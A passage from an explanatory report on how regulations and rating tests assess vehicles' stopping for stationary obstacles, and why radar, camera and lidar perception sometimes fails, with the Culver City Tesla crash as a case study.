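| Actual detection range | Highest speed at 5 m/s² | Highest speed at 2.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 131 km/h | 94 km/h |
| 100 m | 105 km/h | 76 km/h |
| 50 m | 72 km/h | 53 km/h |
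| 30 m | 54 km/h | 40 km/h |

A system that continues at 130 km/h with a detection range of 50 m would break the rule even before a stopped car appeared. A system may also respond to poor conditions by refusing to switch on or by handing control back to the driver.

This principle is older than Regulation 157. In the 2015 discussion, Germany responded to the suppliers' concern about 176 m by proposing that the vehicle's speed adapt to its sensors' performance. GlobalAutoRegs reports that by autumn 2021, the group working on the higher speed limit had combined the detection ranges with strategies for slowing down when range or braking performance is reduced. These strategies partly address France's objection about tyres, but only if the system can determine how much grip the tyres have.

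A system cannot compensate for a loss of range that it has not detected. The regulation requires continuous self-checks and gives the example of confirming that the system has detected an object at or beyond the declared distance at least once since the vehicle started. This check would reveal a sensor that has stopped detecting objects or moved out of position. It is weaker evidence about small targets, since the object at 150 m may have been a lorry, and the system might still miss a pedestrian at half that distance. Grip is even harder to check, because a vehicle has little information about it until it brakes or turns.

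### What counts as clear conditions

Regulation 157 has no separate category called clear conditions. The authority may run the tests in any conditions that allow the system to be active. The baseline case is narrower, and four features define it:

- **Light.** The test takes place in daylight, without a low sun shining into the cameras. Annex 5 sets no minimum brightness, so the tester has to record the conditions.
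- **Surface.** The road is dry. Annex 5 requires at least as much grip as the vehicle needs to achieve the expected result, which here means enough to brake at 5 m/s².
- **Target.** The obstacle is an ordinary mass-produced vehicle, or a soft target that looks like one to the sensors. The motorcycle and pedestrian targets follow similar standards.
- **Line of sight.** Nothing hides the obstacle from the vehicle at any point from the detection range onwards. At 130 km/h, that means a clear view of at least 150 m.

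Annex 5 also requires the tyres to be at the recommended pressure and the load to stay the same once the test has begun.

A vehicle can hit a stopped car because it had too little room or grip to stop, because the car was impossible to see in time, or because the system failed. Clear conditions rule out the first two, so the test measures whether the system recognises the car, decides to brake and brakes hard enough. In fog, investigators would have to establish how far anyone could have seen, and whether the system missed the car or drove too fast for the visibility.

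A weak radar echo or a worn camera can still degrade the signal in good weather, but neither would excuse hitting the stopped car. The declared range already allows for wear, and a single perception error that occurs without any broken part should not lead to a dangerous event.

The line of sight matters because another vehicle can hide the obstacle even in perfect weather. Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h with the minimum permitted gap of 26.7 m behind a car 4.5 m long. If the car ahead swerves around a stopped car at the last moment, the vehicle behind can first detect the stopped car from about 31 m. After a delay of half a second, it needs to brake at about 6.1 m/s². With a clear view and the required detection range of 46 m, 3.7 m/s² would have been enough.

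Leggett and Calcroft (2022), in *Consumer Safety Confidence Framework*, tested this cut-out for the British organisation Thatcham Research. No car with automated lane keeping was on sale at the time, so they used a Toyota C-HR with driver assistance. It followed another car at 60 km/h, about 1.8 to 1.9 seconds behind, until that car changed lanes and revealed a stationary target. They also had the test simulated, and the simulated results agreed well with those from the real car.

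In the simulation, the Toyota began to brake gently, lost track of the stationary target and sped up slightly, then braked sharply. Leggett and Calcroft explain that while the lead car is moving aside, the system has great difficulty distinguishing it from the partly visible car beyond it. A basic system can track only one vehicle ahead, while a more advanced one can identify two or more and respond earlier.

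The Toyota's cruise control probably braked gently at first because its designers expected the driver to respond, so these results are a poor guide to how well an automated driving system would perform. They do show that the moving car makes the test harder, because the system could confuse it with the stopped car and has less time to respond than it would with a clear view of a stopped car alone.

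### Borderline cases

A road contains many things besides upright cars in the middle of the lane, and some of them test the definitions.

The United Nations defines a passable object as one that a vehicle may drive over without unreasonable risk to anyone, whether or not a tyre touches it. The definition has no size limit, so the manufacturer has to decide which objects count as passable. The ban on emergency braking for such objects applies whether the vehicle is driving alone or following a car or motorcycle. A following vehicle may not detect the object until the vehicle ahead has driven over it, which leaves little time to judge what it is.

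Telling a flat piece of cardboard from a concrete block takes time, and the time available depends on the vehicle's speed. With a range of 150 m, a system travelling at 100 km/h can observe an object for about two seconds before it has to brake at 5 m/s². At 130 km/h, it has to start braking almost immediately. It may slow down more gently while it is still identifying the object, since the test penalises only emergency braking. A system that needs more time to identify objects must have a longer range than the minimum or travel more slowly.

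A car stopped half in the lane is a stationary obstacle if the remaining width is too small to pass safely. The approaching vehicle should make an ordinary lane change if it can. Otherwise, it may cross partly into the next lane, provided this does not increase the risk and leaves enough room for everyone. It should aim to keep the extra sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² or less. Moving 1 m to the side then takes at least two seconds, or 72 m at 130 km/h, so the system has to determine the stopped car's position early. If there is no safe way past, the vehicle must stop.

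Regulation 157 does not cover a chain across a private drive, but a driverless taxi could meet one. The chain is a stationary obstacle because it does not move and it blocks the whole lane. At 20 km/h, a vehicle with the same delay and braking needs only about 6 m to stop, but a thin chain is hard for sensors to detect, and a person might also miss it against a dark background. The chain belongs in the baseline case only if an attentive person could see it from at least 6 m away. A chain with reflectors between two painted posts would qualify.

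An overturned lorry on a straight, dry road is a much plainer case because it is large, visible from far away and impossible to drive over. It may still be hard for the software to recognise, because it shows its roof or underside where a standard target shows the back of a car. None of the eight variants specifically requires such a target, although an authority could choose one for the blocked lane. Paragraph 5.2.4 still applies because the lorry is a stationary vehicle, so a system that drove into it would fail the requirement even if it had passed every test.

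If a bend hides the stopped car, the conditions are not clear, even in bright daylight. The vehicle must still stop, but to do so it has to choose the right speed before the car comes into view. On a bend, the length of visible lane is roughly √(8RM), where R is the radius and M is the distance from the middle of the lane to the obstruction on the inside of the bend. With a radius of 500 m and a barrier 3 m away, the system can see about 110 m of its lane, which is enough to stop from 110 km/h. At 130 km/h, the vehicle would be going too fast for that bend even if the road turned out to be empty.

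## The same obstacle in tests of emergency braking and driver assistance

Most new cars have no automated driving system, but official testers check whether they brake for a stopped car. The target is similar to the one in automated lane-keeping tests, but the pass mark differs. Some testers require the vehicle to stop without touching the target, while others accept a collision at reduced speed, which engineers call mitigation. Rating bodies convert the result into points.

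### Emergency braking

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, requires a vehicle approaching a stopped car at any speed from 10 to 80 km/h to avoid all contact with it. During the test, the driver does nothing except release the accelerator after the collision warning. The standard covers cars, vans and light trucks of up to 4,536 kg, and its current text is in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

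Between 70 and 100 km/h, testers run a second version that simulates a driver who reacts to the warning but brakes too gently. One second after the warning, the brake pedal is pressed far enough to produce a deceleration of 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²) without help from the system. If the warning comes at 100 km/h, three seconds before impact, the vehicle travels 28 m before the pedal moves, which leaves 56 m. The driver's braking alone would end in a collision at about 66 km/h, so the system has to raise the deceleration to about 7 m/s² to avoid the collision.

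These tests take place in nearly the same clear conditions as the baseline case, with a minimum light level of 2,000 lux (roughly that of an overcast day). No bridge or sign may hang over the track, and nothing except test equipment may stand within 7.4 m of the vehicle's path on either side, so the tests leave out some ordinary features of a road.

The system must also warn and brake at speeds up to 145 km/h, but NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that this requirement has no performance test. A car travelling at 130 km/h could therefore comply if it brakes but still hits the stopped car.

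Two further tests, both at 80 km/h, check for false braking. In one, the vehicle drives over a steel plate like those road crews lay across trenches. In the other, it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. The vehicle fails if the system adds 0.25 g (2.5 m/s²) or more to the driver's own braking.

UN Regulation No. 152 covers AEB in cars and light vans in Europe, Japan and elsewhere. It requires a passenger car to avoid a stationary target at up to about 40 km/h. From 60 km/h, the top of the tested range, the car may still hit the target at up to 35 km/h. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h removes two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy, but the same result would fail the US test.

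A car that brakes at 9 m/s² from 60 km/h needs 10 m to slow to 35 km/h, the UN result, and 15 m to stop, the US result. It has to start braking only about 0.3 seconds earlier to achieve the US result instead of the UN one.

Euro NCAP runs the stationary-car test at a series of speeds and awards points. Since 2026, its star rating has had four parts, including crash avoidance, and a car needs a minimum score in each, so strong crash protection can't make up for poor crash avoidance. Avoiding the stationary car is still not a minimum requirement, because points from other crash-avoidance tests can compensate for a collision with it.

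### Driver assistance

An emergency braking system acts for a second or two, but a Level 2 assistance system is already controlling the speed as the car approaches a stopped one, so it can cause the conflict itself.

Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer declares the limits within which the system can assist. The authority uses the design description to decide what to examine, and combines an audit with tests on a track and on public roads. UNECE requires the system to warn a driver who is not engaged, and to stop the vehicle if the driver ignores the warnings.

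The manufacturer also has to monitor the system in service. A collision counts as safety-critical if someone needs medical attention or if a safety device such as an airbag deploys. Hitting a stopped car at 10 km/h without injuring anyone would probably not count, although it reveals the same weakness as a fatal crash.

ASEAN NCAP, the rating body for Southeast Asia, tests assistance systems in more varied situations. Its *Test Protocol for Basic Driving Assistance* contains 25 scenarios, all on a closed track. The driver keeps both hands on the wheel if the system requires it, but does not brake, accelerate or help steer. Testers set any adjustable AEB to its lowest level, so the result depends mainly on the assistance system.

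The vehicle approaches a stationary car at 60 km/h on a straight road and at 110 km/h on a curve with a radius of 500 m. At 110 km/h, the assumptions behind Regulation 157 give a stopping distance of about 109 m. On that curve, a car 109 m ahead is almost 12 m, or more than three lane widths, to the side of a line straight ahead of the vehicle. The system has to detect that the car is in the vehicle's lane. Manufacturers may add the test road to the vehicle's map if they demonstrate that this does not change the vehicle's safety performance.

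Other scenarios use a stationary light lorry on a tighter curve, a stationary heavy lorry in rain, and a stationary motorcycle carrying a child, also in rain. In a cut-out scenario, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stationary motorcycle.

ASEAN NCAP has a separate group of car-to-obstacle tests, each run at 60 and 100 km/h in daylight:

- **Cow.** A dummy cow about 1 m tall crosses the road at 3 km/h. It takes 2.1 seconds to walk from the edge of a 3.5 m lane to the middle. At 100 km/h, the vehicle is then 58 m away when the cow enters the lane, and after a half-second delay it needs to brake at about 8.7 m/s².
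- **Wild boar.** The boar is 70 cm tall and crosses at 10 km/h. It enters the lane when a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h is only 17.5 m away, so the system has to react while the boar is still beside the lane.
- **Secondary collision.** A car stands at an angle of 30 degrees in the lane after a crash, and a scooter rider lies on the road 0.3 m from its rear edge. This is the only one of the three in which nothing moves. As with the row of obstacles in Regulation 157, the system has to detect both targets, and here the nearer one is a person.

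The animals and the fallen rider make these tests useful for catching software that recognizes only upright people and ordinary vehicles. The pass rule is less strict than the American one, since the vehicle has to meet the safety criteria in only two of up to three runs. A system that hits the target once in every five approaches would pass a given test about 90% of the time.

China has been moving from voluntary ratings towards mandatory standards. In September 2025 its industry ministry published a draft standard for "combined driver assistance", its term for Level 2 systems, and proposed to apply it to new vehicle types from January 2027. The ministry planned a separate mandatory standard for ADS.

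The draft followed a crash in Anhui province in March 2025 that killed three people in a Xiaomi SU7. According to Xiaomi, the car was travelling at 116 km/h with driver assistance active as it approached a lane closed for roadworks. The system issued a warning and began slowing the car, and the driver took over. Seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h. The crash probably made the standard more urgent, but the timing alone cannot show that it led to any particular test. Unlike the baseline case, the crash happened at night and the obstacle was not a vehicle.

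The main tests compare as follows, with Regulation 157 included as the standard for an automated system:

| Test | Approach speed | Stationary target | Conditions | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 127, no driver braking | 10–80 km/h | Car | Daylight, dry | No contact |
| FMVSS 127, gentle driver braking | 70–100 km/h | Car | Daylight, dry | No contact |
| UN Regulation 152 | 10–60 km/h | Car | Daylight, dry | No contact up to about 40 km/h; impact at no more than 35 km/h from 60 km/h |
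| Euro NCAP | Series of speeds | Car | Daylight, dry | None; points towards a rating |
| UN Regulation 171 | Within the system's design limits | Road users and obstacles | Within the system's design limits | Assistance to a driver who remains responsible |
| ASEAN NCAP, straight road | 60 km/h | Car | Daylight, dry | Safety criteria met in two of three runs |
| ASEAN NCAP, curve | 110 km/h | Car | Daylight, dry | Same |
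| ASEAN NCAP, rain | 60 km/h | Heavy lorry | Moderate rain | Same |
| ASEAN NCAP, secondary collision | 60 and 100 km/h | Fallen rider beside an angled car | Daylight, dry | Same |
| UN Regulation 157 | Up to the system's maximum, at most 130 km/h | Any vehicle, road user or blockage | Any in which the system can be active | Complete stop |

### Why an emergency brake may do less

An emergency braking system waits as long as it can before braking, because a driver approaching a stopped car may be about to change lanes, and braking too early would interfere.

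Moving 2 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed, but the time needed for braking rises with speed. For a car that brakes at 9 m/s², the two times are equal at about 58 km/h. Below that speed, the system can wait until the driver can no longer steer clear and still stop in time. Above it, the system has to brake while the driver could still swerve, and the gap between the two times grows with speed.

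| Speed | Latest point for braking at 9 m/s² | Time to collision at that point | Minimum detection range under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 15 m | 0.9 s | 46 m |
| 80 km/h | 27 m | 1.2 s | 60 m |
| 100 km/h | 43 m | 1.5 s | 90 m |
| 130 km/h | 72 m | 2.0 s | 150 m |

These distances leave out the delay before the brakes take effect, so a real system has to act somewhat earlier. An ADS has no such conflict because it plans the steering as well as the braking, so it can start slowing gently as soon as it recognises the car.

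A miss is also more serious for an ADS than for an AEB system, because no driver is there to notice the obstacle. Suppose a driver overlooks a stopped car once in 10,000 approaches, and AEB prevents nine out of ten of the resulting collisions. If the two failures are independent, the car hits the obstacle once in 100,000 approaches. An ADS that missed one stopped car in ten would hit one in ten, which would make it unusable, even though an AEB system with the same miss rate is valuable.

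A pass under FMVSS 127 is therefore little evidence that a vehicle can drive itself. The United States has no equivalent performance test for ADS yet. The federal agenda of planned rules lists a proposal in which NHTSA would seek comment on how to assess these systems. NHTSA expects to identify behavioural competencies that need objective, repeatable tests.

### The manufacturers' objections

Carmakers opposed FMVSS 127 even though it requires less than Regulation 157. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, their US trade association, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in 2024, as did Toyota and Volkswagen. That November, NHTSA made some technical changes but rejected the main requests.

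The Alliance argued that avoiding all contact was not practicable. Only one of the 2023 models that NHTSA tested could avoid the target at every speed and in every scenario, and it did not do so on every run. NHTSA replied that the law allows it to set standards that force manufacturers to improve their technology. It also pointed out that this model cost less than the market average and never touched the stopped car, only the braking one, at about 5 km/h or less.

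NHTSA also relied on tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), in which vehicles approached a stationary car at 70 km/h. The share of vehicles that avoided it on every run rose from 10% in the 2023 model year to 56% in 2024. The other 44% hit it at least once, and the US rule goes up to 80 km/h, at which a vehicle has 31% more kinetic energy than at 70 km/h.

Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. They argued that the agency already accepts such collisions because it does not require AEB to work at or below that speed. NHTSA answered that the threshold reflects practical problems at low speed, such as in crowded car parks, and does not mean that a collision is acceptable once the system has started braking.

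NHTSA estimated that allowing low-speed contact with pedestrians would cause about 2,200 additional minor injuries, 31 moderate ones, three serious ones and one death a year. Its evidence on collisions between cars is weaker. It estimates a 21.9% chance of a minor injury when the cars' speeds differ by 10 mph (16 km/h), but acknowledges that sparse data on severe injuries at low speeds produce some implausible results. The case for a strict no-contact rule is therefore stronger for pedestrians than for stopped cars. However, the United States averages 1.75 million rear-end crashes a year, so even a small risk per crash could mean many injuries.

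The manufacturers also wanted several attempts at each test, such as a requirement to pass five of seven runs. The Alliance noted that NHTSA's standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated runs. It also noted that grip falls as the road gets warmer, which can lengthen the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 m. NHTSA explained that the brake standard allows repeats because human test drivers vary, whereas a robot presses the pedal in the AEB tests. Many other conditions, such as the age of the asphalt, stay the same from one run to the next, so repeating the test would not remove their effect.

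The variation in grip also seems manageable. At 100 km/h, a car travels 2.8 m in a tenth of a second, so braking slightly earlier would make up for the longer stopping distance. Unreliable perception is a more serious problem, and the proposed rule would have been lenient on it. A car that hit the target in one run out of five on average would have an 85% chance of passing at least five of seven runs, but only a 21% chance of passing all seven.

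The objection about false braking was the hardest to settle. Toyota argued that at higher speeds AEB has to act earlier, when it cannot determine what the driver ahead intends to do. The Alliance warned that drivers behind might be unable to react to sudden braking, and said that NHTSA should have tried to quantify the risk. NHTSA called the concern speculative because no petitioner had shown that the rule would make false braking more frequent. The agency added that it could deal with faulty systems through investigations and recalls, as it had done before.

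NHTSA had no such data either. Its analysis assumed that the rate of false braking would stay the same, and it argued that benefits 17 to 21 times as large as the costs left room for error. That margin is a good reason to proceed despite the uncertainty, but it does not show that the assumption is right. NHTSA acknowledges that the two false-activation tests cover only a small part of what a car encounters on the road.

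### A later deadline

In January 2025 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) report in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the standard.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the compliance date for its automatic emergency braking mandate from September 2029 to September 2031 for most manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small manufacturers. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, calls the change an extension, but the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding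 contact at high speed and in low light.

This partly vindicates the manufacturers, since NHTSA cited the pace of improvement in 2024 as evidence that they could comply by 2029. The agency is also asking for data on practicability and false braking, so the no-contact rule itself may be discussed again.

The delay affects how well emergency brakes must work, not whether cars have them. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), 20 manufacturers have fulfilled a voluntary promise to fit AEB to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg) sold in the United States.

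*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group found the decision especially puzzling because the same government department is speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking. The comparison is partly fair, but a driverless car can start slowing long before an emergency brake would act, so its success would not prove that ordinary cars' emergency brakes are ready for the stricter test.

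## Why vehicles fail to stop for stationary objects

A vehicle has to work out from sensor data what an object ahead is, which lane it is in and whether it is moving. No single sensor measures all three well. Most new cars combine a camera with radar, and most driverless taxis add lidar.

### Radar

A radar sends out radio waves and receives their echoes. The delay of an echo gives the distance to an object. The Doppler effect, a shift in frequency caused by relative motion, gives the speed at which the gap is closing. This works well in moving traffic because a car traveling at a different speed from its surroundings is easy to distinguish.

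A stopped car does not stand out. Seen from a moving vehicle, all stationary objects follow one rule, which *RadarTrack* (2025) uses to separate them from moving ones:

closing speed = v · cos θ

where v is the vehicle's speed and θ is the angle between its direction of travel and the object. At 100 km/h, the gap to a stopped car straight ahead closes at 27.78 m/s. The gap to a bridge 100 m away and 5 m above the radar closes at 27.74 m/s. Most automotive radars have a speed resolution of only about 0.25 m/s, according to *SAFERad* (2025). An object 100 m ahead would have to be more than 13 m from the vehicle's path to differ by that much, so road signs and manhole covers also return almost the same speed as the stopped car.

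The bridge and the car differ in height, but conventional automotive radar measures height poorly. Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception*, attribute this to the radar's narrow vertical field of view. They also list small metal objects, such as drinks cans, as a cause of false braking. In driving data they cite from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, AEB braked ten times without the driver intervening. Overhead structures triggered two of these events, and a plastic container and a metal plate on the road triggered two more.

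Designers often dealt with the problem by discarding stationary echoes. Scholtes and Eckstein explain that radar detects stopped cars well, but that the software often ignores them, especially if they were not moving earlier. If the radar tracked a car while it braked to a halt, the system keeps it as a target, but it may ignore a car that had already stopped when it came into range. A system can therefore pass a test with a braking vehicle ahead and still hit a car that was already stopped.

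Some software also discards weak echoes, which are more likely to be noise. Pedestrians and motorcycles reflect much less than cars, and a car reflects less at an angle than when the radar faces its back or side.

Researchers still filter out stationary echoes for some purposes. *Fast Rule-Based Clutter Detection in Automotive Radar Data* (2021) excludes them because some false detections are indistinguishable from reflections off the ground. *RaMOD* (2026) suppresses the part of the signal that matches a stationary world before looking for moving objects. That is reasonable for this task, but a vehicle that uses such a detector needs another way to detect stopped cars.

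### Cameras

A camera image contains much of the information that radar lacks, including the car's outline and its position relative to the lane markings. The software has to recognise what the image shows, and it usually learns to do so from labelled examples. The back of an ordinary car in daylight is among the most common examples in any collection of road images, so it is one of the easiest objects for a camera system to recognise.

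Unusual objects are harder to recognize because many networks can only label objects with classes from a fixed list. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a network has no "none of these" option and tends to be overconfident about objects it has never encountered. If the list includes roads, cars and people but not sofas, the network will mislabel a sofa, possibly as road.

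A vehicle can also fail to stop for a familiar object seen from an unfamiliar side. In 2016 a Tesla in Florida drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing its path, killing the Tesla's driver. US investigators found that the system was not designed to detect a lorry crossing in front of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. safety board opens investigation into second Tesla Autopilot crash* (2018). They also found that no carmaker's technology of that model year was designed to brake for crossing traffic. The trailer was moving, but a lorry stopped across the lane presents the same view.

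Software can detect obstacles by their shape, without identifying what they are. *Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to do this with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from the shift between their images. The method counts any surface that rises steeply enough from the road as an obstacle.

The weakness of this method is its accuracy at long range. With the camera used, whose lenses were 21 cm apart, an object shifts by 24 pixels between the two images at 20 m but by less than 5 pixels at 100 m. A measurement error of a quarter of a pixel changes the calculated distance by about 20 cm at 20 m and about 5 m at 100 m. At that distance, it is hard to tell whether a small object stands on the road or is part of its surface.

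### Lidar

Lidar measures distance and shape directly, so it can detect an object even if the object is stationary or unrecognised. The main limit is the number of laser pulses that hit the object. Neighbouring beams spread apart as they travel, so the number of hits falls with the square of the distance. The figures below assume beams 0.2 degrees apart in both directions and a surface that returns every pulse.

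| Distance | Hits on the back of a car (1.8 × 1.5 m) | Hits on a box (40 × 30 cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 355 | 16 |
| 50 m | 89 | 4 |
| 100 m | 22 | 1 |
| 150 m | 10 | Fewer than 1 on average |

A dark surface absorbs much of the light, so the real numbers can be lower. A chain can hang in the gap between two rows of beams and return almost nothing. (Waymo has recalled software over collisions with chains and gates.)

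Measurements on real roads show that lidar data on obstacles are sparse. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) drove a car with a 128-beam lidar past objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards. An object produced fewer than 50 points on average. They labelled objects up to 150 m away, but their benchmark counts only those within 50 m that have more than five points. Under the assumptions behind Regulation 157, a range of 50 m is enough for a vehicle travelling at up to 72 km/h, so the benchmark provides no evidence about detection at the longer distances needed at motorway speeds.

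### Tracking and maps

Every sensor produces some false detections, so software usually combines several measurements before it treats an object as real. This process, called tracking, predicts where the object should be next and checks whether a new detection appears there. If a tracker requires five detections in a row at ten per second, confirming an object takes half a second, during which a vehicle at 130 km/h travels 18 m. A missed detection may restart the count and lengthen the delay.

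Tracking can also go wrong after the system has accepted an object. Scholtes and Eckstein describe radar reflections that jump from the back of a lorry to its cab, which makes the lorry seem farther away than it is. Strong echoes from guard-rail posts can look like an object moving along with the vehicle.

Maps help with the bridge problem because software can discount echoes from a mapped bridge. But a car that has stopped under the bridge returns an echo from nearly the same place, and the software may discount that too. Software that uses guard rails to find the edges of the road, and ignores everything beyond them, has a similar problem. If it misjudges a curve, it can place a stopped car outside the road.

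### Detected but not acted on

In some collisions the sensors register the obstacle but the software rejects it. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an armchair on the road. The lidar returned points from the chair, but a conventional network labelled them "road". That label would not cause a planner to brake. Making the vehicle slow down whenever the network is uncertain would not help much, since Nekrasov and colleagues found that their models often gave unknown objects a familiar label with high confidence.

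In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), three camera-based networks classified between 35% and 69% of obstacle pixels as drivable. The networks were trained on only 200 images, so production systems should do much better, but the test shows that software can analyse an obstacle and still classify the way as clear.

The software may also classify an object as harmless or outside the vehicle's path, sometimes by design. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects less than 5 cm high as non-hazardous, which is sensible for a flat piece of wood but less so for a plank with nails in it. Finally, the software may identify a possible hazard, but with too little confidence to trigger braking.

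The right fix depends on why the vehicle failed to stop. More training images may help if the software mistakes an armchair for road, but they will not help if it recognises the armchair and then applies a rule that discards it. A better sensor may not help in either case.

### Misses and false braking

Designers must decide how much evidence of an obstacle the software needs before it brakes. Requiring less evidence makes the vehicle less likely to miss a stopped car but more likely to brake for nothing. Because the road ahead is usually clear, even a very low rate of false alarms produces many of them.

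Suppose a system decides once a second whether to brake for an obstacle. In 10,000 hours of driving, it makes 36 million decisions. If it meets a real stationary obstacle once every 100 hours, it meets 100 of them in that time. The error rates below are assumptions that illustrate the effect of moving the threshold.

| Evidence required | Share of obstacles missed | False alarms per decision | Obstacles missed | False brakings | Share of brakings that are false |
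|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 360 | 78% |
| Moderate | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5 | 36 | 27% |
| A lot | 20% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 20 | About 4 | 4% |

At the most sensitive setting, more than 99.99% of decisions are correct, but almost four out of five brakings are false. These false brakings occur about once every 28 hours, and each could cause a rear-end collision. The least sensitive setting nearly eliminates false braking but misses one obstacle in five. In a driverless car, where nobody can step in, those misses could cause 20 collisions for every 100 obstacles.

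A second sensor can reduce both missed obstacles and false braking. This example assumes two sensors at the most sensitive setting, with independent errors. If the vehicle brakes only when both report an obstacle, it almost never brakes falsely but misses about two obstacles instead of one. If it brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses almost none but brakes falsely about 720 times.

A system that requires its camera and radar to agree can look good on average but still miss many obstacles of a particular type. If the camera fails to recognise 30% of lorries parked at an angle, the system will miss at least 30% of those lorries, however good the radar is.

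The imbalance also appears in real data. The STU validation set has 193,879,969 lidar points, of which 87,499 belong to unexpected objects, according to *ReinSeg* (2026). That is about one point in 2,200, even though the recordings were made mostly to capture such objects. At a threshold that catches 95% of the obstacle points, Li and colleagues' method wrongly flags 1.43% of the ordinary ones, or roughly 2.8 million false points against 83,000 correct ones. Software can remove many of the false points by looking for compact clusters, but it may also lose small obstacles.

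### The Culver City crash

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S hit a parked fire truck on a motorway in Culver City, California. The truck stood diagonally across the lane with its emergency lights on while its crew attended an earlier crash. The Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was active, but the driver was still responsible for watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last 15 seconds before the crash in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

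| Time before impact | Events |
|---|---|
| 15 to 8 s | The Tesla follows a vehicle at a distance of 9 to 14 m and accelerates from 14 to 29 km/h. |
| 7 to 4 s | It follows a different, larger vehicle at 34 km/h. The gap shrinks from 45 to 33 m as that vehicle slows. |
| 4 to 3 s | The larger vehicle moves to the right to go around the fire truck. |
| 3 to 0.5 s | The Tesla no longer detects a vehicle ahead and accelerates towards its set speed of 129 km/h. |
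| 0.49 s | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver. |
| 0 s | The Tesla hits the truck at 50 km/h. Neither the driver nor the AEB has braked. |

The Tesla travelled about 35 m in the last three seconds. At 34 km/h, it could have stopped in about 14 m, even with gentle emergency braking of 5 m/s² and a half-second delay. The car was less than 7 m from the truck when the warning came. Even if it had braked immediately at 9 m/s², it would have hit the truck at about 26 km/h.

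The acceleration shows that the system's decision logic failed as well as its detection. The cruise control adjusted the car's speed to the vehicle ahead. When it no longer detected one, it treated the lane as clear and returned to the speed the driver had set. A person might have wondered why the vehicle ahead had slowed down and swerved.

The emergency brake might have compensated for this, but Tesla told the NTSB that the brake required the radar and the camera to agree, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent recognition. The truck's diagonal position may have made the truck harder for both sensors to recognize. The investigators had no camera data, so they could not establish which sensor had failed to identify the truck.

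The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to a design that allowed the driver to disengage from driving, and to the driver's use of the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 78 seconds of that time. The driver had been having coffee and a bagel and never saw the truck.

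The crash is a poor guide to current sensors. The car was built in 2014, and Tesla began fitting new cars with different hardware in October 2016 and started to drop radar in 2021. Dropping radar eliminates ambiguous echoes but also an independent measurement of distance. Other manufacturers have adopted imaging radar, which can measure height, and driverless taxis with lidar can measure the shape of a parked truck. Ordinary emergency brakes have also improved, as the IIHS tests with a stationary car show. But designers still have to choose how much evidence to require before a vehicle brakes.

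### Datasets of unexpected obstacles

Researchers test whether software can detect objects it was not trained to identify. In 2016, Pinggera and colleagues created Lost and Found, the first public dataset for this purpose. It contains 112 video sequences from 13 street settings, with 37 types of obstacle such as pallets, tyres and toy cars. Their best methods detected obstacles as low as 5 cm at 20 m, within which a vehicle could stop from about 43 km/h. These methods detected about 40% of the average obstacle's area, with three false detections per image. At the top processing speed of 20 images a second, that would be 60 false detections a second, too many for a vehicle to brake for each one.

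In 2021, Chan and colleagues published SegmentMeIfYouCan, which has a separate test for obstacles on the road. The test contains 327 images, some taken at night or in snow, and covers 31 types of obstacle, including tree stumps and stuffed toys. The software being tested scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to an obstacle. The main measure is average precision, calculated for pixels instead of whole objects.

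The best method in 2021 had an average precision of 85.1%, but it missed 136 of 388 obstacles and reported 151 that did not exist, even when an overlap of little more than a quarter was enough to count as a detection.

By September 2026, *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) had raised the score on the same test to 95.5%. When set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels, its method wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless pixels, compared with 0.8% for the best method in 2021. It was much less accurate at outlining individual obstacles, with an average precision of 41.7%. It also took 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card. A vehicle at 130 km/h travels 278 m in that time, so the method would need to be far faster to be used for braking.

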